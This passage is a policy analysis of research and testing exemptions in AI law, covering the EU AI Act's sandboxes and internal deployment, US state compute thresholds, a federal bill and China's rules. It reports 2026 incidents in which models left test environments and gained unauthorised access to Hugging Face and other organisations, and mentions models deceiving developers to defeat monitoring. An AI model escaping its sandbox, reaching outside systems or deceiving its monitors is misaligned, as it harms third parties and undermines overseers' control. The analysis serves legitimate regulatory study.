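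Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* entry gives 2 August 2026 as the date the extended testing provisions began to apply. The rules that classify medical devices as high-risk do not apply until August 2028. Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, so it is uncertain how far a hospital must follow it before then.

### Ways around the testing rules

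Meszaros and colleagues describe four hypothetical ways a developer might try to test a system on real patients while claiming to be doing laboratory testing. They report no case of anyone doing this.

In one version of silent running, a device in a hospital room streams conversations between doctors and patients to the developer's laboratory, where the model makes its predictions. A developer could also build a simulation and keep feeding small amounts of live data into it, so that a supposedly artificial environment comes to resemble a real ward. A third option is to split a diagnostic product into several systems. The developer would submit the image-preparation system for an approved test and keep the two diagnostic models in the laboratory, where they would benefit from the live data without appearing in the test plan.

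The fourth route is to test abroad. A Belgian company collects data to train its model, then hires a company in India to try the model on patients there.

Meszaros and colleagues expect these schemes to fail because they read Article 2 as applying the Act to any system that affects people in the EU, wherever the provider or the computers are. That is a good answer to the first three schemes, where the patients are in Europe. But a regulator would still have to find out about the test, and unannounced inspections are of limited use until it does.

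This answer is weaker for the Indian example. If the patients, doctors and predictions are all in India, the test probably affects no one in the EU. The company would have to comply with the Act when it brought the product to Europe, and it might then have to show that results from Indian hospitals hold for European patients. The Act would still do little for the people on whom the company had tested the model.

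Meszaros and colleagues recommend defining real-world conditions more clearly, especially with regard to silent running, and requiring transparency from research projects with private partners. A clearer definition would help honest hospitals most, since they are the ones likely to abandon a useful study when they can't tell which rules apply.

### Whether sandboxes become lasting exemptions

There is little experience with AI sandboxes so far. The Act originally required every member state to have access to one by 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern counted only one sandbox in operation in August 2025, in Spain. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans.

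Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on it for the compliance guidelines it published that December. Common EU rules for sandboxes have taken longer. The Commission invited comments on a draft until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice, and the rules were still a draft that March, when the EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for EU institutions, commented on them.

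Critics worry that a temporary scheme could become a permanent way to avoid the rules. *Testbed Europe* describes the Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation" and asks who bears the uncertainty of new technology while regulators learn. Some of the sandbox rules support this concern. The Act sets no maximum stay in a sandbox, and the public sees an exit report only if both the developer and the authority agree. An authority that has spent a year helping a company may also be reluctant to stop the project. Marcelin adds that developers might choose the country with the least strict sandbox.

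Supporters can reply that a sandbox does not give anyone permission to sell a system. The developer remains liable for damage, and the authority can end the test. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so a sandbox may be the only time a regulator examines a system such as a hiring tool before release, and that examination improves safety.

Most evidence from actual sandboxes comes from financial technology. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telecommunications companies offer mobile money under relaxed rules, and five years later it issued formal guidelines for the whole industry. A 2020 World Bank study of 73 financial sandboxes found that tests ran for between three months and two years. More than two-thirds lasted at least a year, which is long by the standard of Article 60.

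Marcelin also cites research suggesting that financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised investment, and a World Bank warning that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. This evidence does not show whether customers in the sandbox tests were safer.

The comparison with finance is also limited because financial companies often need a licence to trade, and a sandbox can let them operate without one. Most AI developers need no licence, so a sandbox has less to exempt them from. This makes the fear of lasting exemptions less convincing, but it also gives developers less reason to join. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists attractiveness to providers as one of the schemes' main challenges, along with capacity and coordination. At present, low participation seems a likelier problem than participants staying indefinitely.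 Developers who want to move quickly can test under Article 60 instead, and in some countries they can begin if the regulator does not reply within 30 days.

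## Unreleased models used inside the company that built them

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases it. It can last a few months or the model's whole life. The testing rules apply when a developer decides to try a system outside the laboratory. A company that uses its own model in-house makes no such decision, and it may not regard the work as a test. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. He also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

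Most goods can do little harm until customers have them, and rules that begin at release are based on that assumption. It holds much less well for an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks on its own. Before release, a company's engineers can have an agent write code for existing products, run experiments for the next model and work on computers connected to the internet. If the agent gets into another organisation's systems, it harms that organisation before it has been put on sale.

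AI companies already rely heavily on agents for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. It also reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that top researchers' agent bills reached $23,000 a day.

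These rates measure whether an agent finished its task, not whether it stayed within its permissions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier post with the same title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. If only release triggers the AI Act, they can scale up or carry on long before the Act applies.

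### Apollo Research's case for covering internal use

The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment, whereas a California law expressly covers the risks of internal use. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the Act can still apply to internal deployment. Apollo's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the argument, and Pistillo's chapter develops it. Both start from Article 2(1), which sets out whom the Act applies to.

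The most direct way to bring an internal model under the EU AI Act is through the term "putting into service", which Article 3 defines to include supply for the developer's own use. A company that gives a coding agent to its engineers in Paris has arguably supplied a system for its own use in the EU. The definition of an AI system does not require users outside the company, and if the company built the agent for in-house coding, then in-house coding is its intended purpose.

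Other parts of Article 2(1) depend on where people use the system or its results. A company can count as a deployer if its staff in the EU use the agent, even if a team in another country built it. The Act may also apply when the agent runs outside the EU and staff in the EU use its output, such as a new training method. A company that kept both the agent and its results outside the EU would probably avoid these provisions.

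Apollo Research also considers whether in-house use could count as placing on the market. Placing on the market requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, and an EU regulation on deforestation defines a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list use for internal processes as an example of market placement. But Pistillo has doubts about this reading, because if every business use counted as market placement, lawmakers would hardly have needed "putting into service" as a separate trigger for a developer's own use.

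Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it may have little effect by itself. A coding agent for engineers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so it would face few requirements as a system. The demanding requirements for powerful models, such as assessing and reducing the risk of large-scale harm, are in the chapter on general-purpose models. Apollo Research therefore needs a further argument to show that those requirements apply to the model inside the system.

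Apollo Research reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as covering planning, training and later refinement, but ending when the developer deploys the system, inside or outside the company. This is a natural reading for systems, since "putting into service" includes own use.

The distinction between testing a model and using it is harder to apply in practice, because companies often evaluate a model by letting their staff work with it. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it deployed several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" during late-stage training. An engineer who uses one of these versions to fix a real bug is also testing it.

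### Recital 97 and purely internal processes

Putting a general-purpose model into service does not by itself trigger the EU AI Act's obligations for such models, so Apollo Research relies on recital 97. Under the recital, a model counts as being on the market once the developer builds it into one of its own systems and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this describes most serious internal use, because a bare model can do little until the company gives it software, access to data and permission to act, and those additions make it part of a system.

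The recital then exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause.

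Suppose a company uses an unreleased model in a coding agent that maintains the software behind its public chatbot. The chatbot is a service to others, so to qualify for the exception the company would have to argue that the agent is not essential to providing it. If the agent succeeded at only a quarter of such tasks, as OpenAI's agents did in October, the company could argue that its engineers still did the essential work. That argument will weaken as agents improve. If the model also has systemic risk, the word "always" seems to rule out the exception.

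The company could still point to another sentence of Recital 97, which excludes a model from the definition of a general-purpose model if developers use it before market placement solely for research, development and prototyping. A model outside that definition cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, however capable it is. Pistillo could respond that the company placed the model on the market by building it into a working agent, so the research period is over. The outcome may depend on which sentence of the recital a court applies first.

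Basing so much on a recital is also risky, because a recital can't change the definition of market placement in Article 3. Pistillo rejects a broad research exemption based on recital 109 for a similar reason. To be consistent, he has to read recital 97 as explaining the definition, not extending it. He can argue this because Article 3 does not specify when a model inside a system reaches the market. Companies that rely on the exception for purely internal processes have the same problem, since it appears only in recital 97.

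In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš (2026) cautiously reaches a conclusion similar to Apollo Research's, warning that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. Andrš considers this especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because that process often involves internal deployment. If the Act applied only on release, a company could use one unreleased model to build another, and repeat this several times, before the Act imposed any duties on it.

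### The view that the Act is product law

Other legal experts doubt that the Act reaches this far. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" because it is built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. Product law mainly regulates what a manufacturer supplies, and generally leaves accidents in the manufacturer's own workshop to other laws, such as those on workplace safety, liability and computer crime.

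Gori stops short of saying that unreleased models are exempt, and finds no clear consensus. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers take the firmer view that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

The wording of Article 2(8) supports the view that even dangerous tests are exempt, since it excludes "any" testing before release or service and makes no exception for danger. The provision on real-world testing does little to support the opposing view, because its definition hardly fits an agent that breaks out of a laboratory. There is also a practical argument for the exemption, because developers run security tests to find dangerous abilities before release, and some might test less if every test brought the Act's full duties.

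Other laws would not necessarily fill the gap. Soares reports that Gori also raised the EU's Product Liability Directive, which gives manufacturers a possible defence when they lose control of a product unwillingly. If an AI agent escaped, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the company did not want the escape, or whether to examine the company's precautions.

Apollo Research also accepts that the Act does not cover tests before deployment, so the dispute is mostly about when deployment begins. If a company's engineers already use a model as an everyday tool, Article 2(8) may no longer exempt later safety tests of that model.

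| Situation | Apollo Research's reading | Product-law reading |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training or laboratory tests that nobody yet uses as a tool | Exempt under Article 2(8) | Exempt under Article 2(8) |
| An unreleased model in a coding agent for staff in the EU | Covered, because the system is in service and the model counts as being on the market | No duties for the model, because the company has not supplied it to anyone else |
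| The same agent, with its users and results entirely outside the EU | Probably outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| A security test of an unreleased model that staff in the EU already use | Probably covered | Exempt as testing |
| A model built and used only to study how models deceive people | Exempt under Article 2(6) | Exempt under Article 2(6) |

### Whether doing AI research is a "sole purpose"

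A company might try to avoid the dispute over deployment by calling an unreleased model a research model. Article 2(6) has no time limit, so a model that qualified could stay in use for years without coming under the Act.

Apollo Research reads the exclusion narrowly. A model that a company trained for eventual sale fails the sole-purpose test even if only researchers have used it so far. If the company trained the model only for its own researchers, the answer depends on what they use it for. Using it to study why other models deceive people would probably count as science, but using it to make the company's next product cheaper to run would be product-oriented research.

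A general-purpose model can easily serve both scientific research and its developer's business. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini models, designs new algorithms that may well interest scientists. Google also used them in its business. Pistillo cites Google DeepMind's statement that AlphaEvolve improved Google's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models it runs on.

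OpenAI's stated aims are similarly mixed. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety and on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI also expects automated research to lower the cost of advanced AI. A model that serves both aims does not have science as its sole purpose.

A model that fails that test does not immediately fall under the Act, because recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also exempts product-oriented research before release or first use. Apollo Research's summary oversimplifies by describing such research as falling within the Act. Whether the Act applies therefore depends again on when deployment began.

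The company could also cite Article 3(63), which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. An unreleased model that writes code for its successor is literally being used for development. The article also omits the word "sole", which appears only in recital 97.

Lawmakers probably meant research on the model itself, since a prototype is normally what developers are testing. The broader reading would exempt companies when they use one powerful model to build another, which would be odd because recital 110 includes models that train other models among the sources of systemic risk.

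### Models that left their test environments

In 2026, three companies reported that their models had got into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to the company's technical report, as quoted by Andrš, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies in a cybersecurity test, as though they were part of the exercise.

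OpenAI's models had also left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report that the Act required on this incident. If so, the Commission must believe the Act covers at least some testing incidents. No court has yet considered whether it does.

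The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders without reaching a customer. It is less helpful for deciding whether the research exemption applies. Under Apollo Research's reading, that would depend on whether OpenAI's staff already used the research model in their daily work or were only testing it, and "internal-only" could describe either. It would also matter whether any of the other models involved were already on the market, because Article 2(8) does not protect tests of a model that the company has already released. Release status matters for the Claude and Gemini incidents for the same reason.

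### The AI Office's response

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

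The AI Office began by requesting information from providers of the most advanced models around the world. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's breaches. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

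The Commission reads the Act broadly. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Pre-training is the first main stage of training and happens long before a model has any users. Lexis+, a legal research service, notes that the Commission also accepts in a question-and-answer paper that some duties, such as notification, relate to the development stage.

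This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). These duties may, like those for high-risk systems, take effect at release but also cover choices made during development. That reading would encourage developers to take care, but it would not let the AI Office intervene during training, and the duties would never apply to a model that stayed in-house.

The Commission could instead argue that the special rules on systemic risk in Article 55 override the general exclusion. Article 55 and the opening of the Code of Practice support assessing models before release, but Pistillo warns against inferring too much from this. A duty to manage a covered model's risks during development does not establish that the Act covers a model the company never intends to release. The Commission would still need recital 97 or a similar argument to cover OpenAI's internal-only model.

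The Commission may soon have to choose its argument. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

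An investigation on that basis might not have to settle the research model's status. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's duties for the models it sells include controlling the experiments it runs to develop them. The company would presumably reply that Article 2(8) excludes those experiments.

Stanciuc also reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. A European victim would strengthen the political case for acting more than it would strengthen Apollo Research's legal case, which depends on where people supply or use the system and its output, not on where it causes damage.

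Even if the Act applies, some of the AI Office's powers are poorly suited to internal models. The Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but a company has nothing to recall if it never sold the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and moved to a different one. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problem. Such limits seem a better remedy for internal use because they restrict what an agent can reach.

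Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, is more confident about the existing powers. He thinks the AI Office mainly needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. These would help it investigate, but they would not determine whether an unreleased model is within the Act's scope.

### What the Code of Practice asks before release

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out how providers can meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers much of the period before release and lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

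Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Pistillo quotes their promise to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they find those risks acceptable. In-house use appears to be included, so a company that found an agent too dangerous would have to stop its own engineers from using it, regardless of what triggers the Act's obligations. But the company makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, and it may be reluctant to give up a tool its researchers depend on.

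Signatories must also write a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, they must describe how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they intend to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. After a serious incident, they must reassess the risks and add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable.

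The Code also requires providers to assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. For an internal coding agent, a company might name one manager who answers for its access to outside networks and another who checks that the controls work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, interprets this commitment and concentrates on how to assign the responsibilities because it finds the greatest need for clarification there.

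Pandit suggests that regulators check whether companies are keeping these commitments. This could work well where the Act already applies, because the Code gives the AI Office a detailed standard for judging a company's risk assessment. Although OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, their models still got into other organisations' systems. The missing RubyGems report also suggests that companies may not report reliably without a regulator to check, although the incident happened before the AI Office had its enforcement powers.

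The Code can't make up for a gap in the Act's scope. If a court ruled that the Act does not cover an internal research model, the AI Office could not fine the company under the Act for breaking its promises about that model. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, and they can drop limits they set for themselves, such as Anthropic's short wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research.

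Some of the Code's requirements also depend on release. Signatories prepare a Model Report before they place a model on the market. If in-house use does not count as market placement, a company could keep its most capable research model unreleased and never have to tell the AI Office how its engineers use it.

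## Exemptions based on the developer, the model's size or public access

The European dispute over unreleased models depends on why a company built a model and when it started to use it, and outsiders can rarely see either. Some lawmakers have chosen tests that are easier to check. California, New York and Illinois base their rules mainly on the computing used to build a model and its developer's revenue. China's rules on generative AI depend on whether a service is open to the public, while the exemption in a European human rights treaty depends on whether testing could interfere with people's rights.

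### Size thresholds in three American states

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A training run of that size would take about 230 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations a second. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

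Neither threshold mentions research, but the first works as a research exemption because academic projects rarely come near it. In its findings, the legislature says it aims to keep track of the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. Unlike the EU's pre-market exclusion, the compute threshold doesn't depend on release. SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations, though some duties begin later.

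New York and Illinois adopted the same two thresholds. New York's governor first signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025. The governor signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) highlight its requirement for annual independent audits, which the other two states don't have. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, so a national company would struggle to avoid all three.

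| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | The same |
| University exemption | None | Accredited New York universities doing academic AI research | None |
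| Outside access that is not deployment | Mainly to develop or evaluate the model | The same | Mainly to research, develop or evaluate the model |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |

### Giving a model to outside testers

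In all three states, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The report covers details such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments.

Giving a model to outside evaluators does not count as deployment if evaluation is the primary purpose. This is sensible, because otherwise a company would have to publish its risk findings before the evaluators had produced any. The Illinois General Assembly also exempted access for "researching" the model, which clearly covers a university group that wants to study how an unreleased model represents grammar. In California and New York, the group would have to argue that its study is a kind of evaluation.

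"Primary purpose" is looser than the EU's "sole purpose", and a company could exploit that. It could give 50 business customers early access to a model, ask them for comments and let them use the model in their ordinary work. The company would call this an evaluation, though the customers might see it as a new product. None of the three definitions limits the number of testers, the length of their access or what they may do with the output.

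### What the states require for internal use

A company's own employees are not a third party, so the company can let them use a model indefinitely without publishing a transparency report. The states deal with internal use through separate duties on large developers. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally". The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the danger that a model used in-house might get around human oversight.

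Large developers must also send a state agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws. Illinois law sets no later start date for this duty, so it seems to begin in January 2027, a year before developers must have a framework.

These rules plainly apply to some models that nobody outside the company can use, while it remains unclear whether the EU AI Act applies to such models. But they cover only catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

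The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. That condition apparently would not have covered the 2026 incidents in which models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to defeat their monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

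The revenue threshold creates a larger gap. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and use it only to build a better model. With nothing to sell, it would have no revenue and would not be a large developer. It would therefore not need a framework or have to send summaries of risk from internal use. Because it would never deploy the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report either. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

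### Universities and the companies they create

New York is the only one of the three states with an explicit university exemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that SB 53 has no equivalent. The New York exemption covers accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. It also covers Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to the state's research institutions. The exemption doesn't cover a New York university's commercial work, and a university in Massachusetts can't claim it even if its model operates in New York.

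The exemption makes little difference while universities remain far below 10^26 operations. If one ever passed that threshold, the revenue test might not protect it, because the test counts all revenue, not just income from AI. A large private university with a hospital can take in more than $500 million a year. In Illinois it would then have the same duties as a large AI company.

The New York and Illinois laws may not cover public universities, because both define the "person" who can be a developer as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. The University of Illinois therefore seems to fall outside the Illinois law, while Northwestern, a private university in the same state, does not. This distinction is hard to justify as a way of protecting research, since the two universities could run identical experiments.

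Exempt work could reach customers without the usual duties through a university spin-out. Suppose a New York university trains a frontier model for research and transfers it to a company founded by its professors. The company fine-tunes the model with another 10^24 operations and sells access to it. The model is still a frontier model, because its total includes the original training run. But New York defines a frontier developer by the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the company has used only one percent of the threshold.

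The regulator's best argument would be that transferring a model to a company isn't academic research, so the university loses its exemption and must publish a transparency report when it hands the model over. That would leave the legal duty with the university, which may no longer control the product.

Under the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, a recipient of all a developer's intellectual property rights in a frontier model also took over the developer's responsibilities. The National Law Review describes the university exemption in an earlier version as conditional. The final text has no such transfer rule. A university could easily avoid the old rule by keeping a minor right in the model, but improving the rule would have been better than dropping it.

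### Four models measured against the threshold

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). About two of these process the token, and about four adjust the model afterwards. The table applies this rule to an academic model, a model just under the threshold, and a large "teacher" model with a smaller "student" trained on its output. All but the academic model are hypothetical.

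| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic résumé ranker built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 8 × 10^9 | 3.6 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^24 | About 58 times lower |
| Model just under the threshold | 8 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 | 9.6 × 10^25 | 4 percent lower |
| Large teacher model | 10^12 | 4 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.4 times higher |
| Student distilled from the teacher | 7 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^12 | 2.1 × 10^24 | About 48 times lower |

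The academic model is well below the compute threshold, even though its compute figure includes the entire original training run, for which Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens. The university team's fine-tuning adds almost nothing. The main advantage of a compute threshold for researchers is that they can use a short calculation to tell whether they are exempt, without having to prove their intentions.

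The second model might soon lose its exemption, because all three states also count the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. If the developer uses another 5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and the model is covered. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by dividing training into stages, but it can plan to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and have a model hardly any weaker than one just over the threshold.

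An outsider would struggle to check such a figure, because published weights show how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens its developer used. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is a more serious problem for the threshold. The student needs less than one percent of the teacher's training compute, yet it can come close to the teacher on the tasks it has learned. The student would stay below the threshold even if the compute used to generate its training text were counted. At two operations per parameter per token, generating five trillion tokens would take the teacher 10^25 operations, bringing the student's total to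 about 1.2 × 10^25, or an eighth of the threshold.

The student would exceed the threshold only if the law also counted the teacher's training. The state laws count modifications that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", but a student trained from scratch on a teacher's output is a new model. An earlier version of the RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models. The final version follows California's definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and leaves them out.

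A developer that distils its own large model into a smaller one still has a framework for its larger models and may well apply the same safeguards to the smaller one. But another company that distils the same model through a public interface may have no duties under these laws.

### Cheap models with dangerous abilities

Compute predicts danger even less well for specialised models. If a laboratory trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three trillion units of genetic sequence, training would take about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/800 of the threshold, even if the model turned out to be good at designing viruses. A much larger version might also be exempt, because the state laws cover only foundation models designed for general output.

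President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models of this kind, trained mainly on biological sequences, if training used more than 10^23 operations. The threshold for other models was 10^26. The hypothetical virus model would have exceeded the lower figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A special threshold is useful only for dangers that lawmakers have already identified, and it brings more academic biology under the rules.

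The EU AI Act uses its main threshold more flexibly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that level. The Commission could therefore designate a strong distilled model, though perhaps not a narrow biological one, which may not count as general-purpose. This power also leaves developers less certain than a fixed number would.

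California's lawmakers accepted in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation. Their threshold could become outdated fairly quickly. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, developers could in three years use 1.25 × 10^25 operations to reproduce a model that now takes 10^26, and the law would not cover the new model.

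### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would replace much of this state legislation. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and California's definition of "deploy", so access for outside evaluators would still not count as deployment. But it changes how the law identifies large developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors' June draft used $500 million in yearly revenue. The July bill instead combines revenue with spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

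A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over that period would count as large. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would count as very large and need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, argued that tying coverage to research and development investment would spare smaller innovators, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

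Spending is a better measure of a developer's size than revenue alone. A company that had earned $60 million and spent $5 billion in three years would count as large under the bill but not under the state laws. A university with a hospital that brings in a lot of revenue would not count as large unless it also spent $1 billion on AI, so it would hardly need an exemption. But because the bill sets minimums for both revenue and spending, a start-up that spends billions and sells nothing would still avoid the duties of a large developer.

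The bill is stricter than the state laws on incidents because it would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This emergency power would apply to all frontier developers, including the start-up with no revenue, and to models still in training.

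The official in charge could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, which would make the gap for distilled and specialised models harder to close. The bill tells this official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, since they let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

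The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, such as transparency, audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets and mentions no exemption for universities.

The bill is still far from becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

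### China's public-access test

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. A draft from April 2023 was considerably broader and covered the research and development of generative AI products.

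This exclusion applies to any developer, whatever its identity, size or motives. A company preparing a commercial chatbot is exempt, just as a university would be, until it opens the chatbot to the public. The company must then follow rules on content, users' personal information and training data, and must have used data and underlying models from lawful sources. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities.

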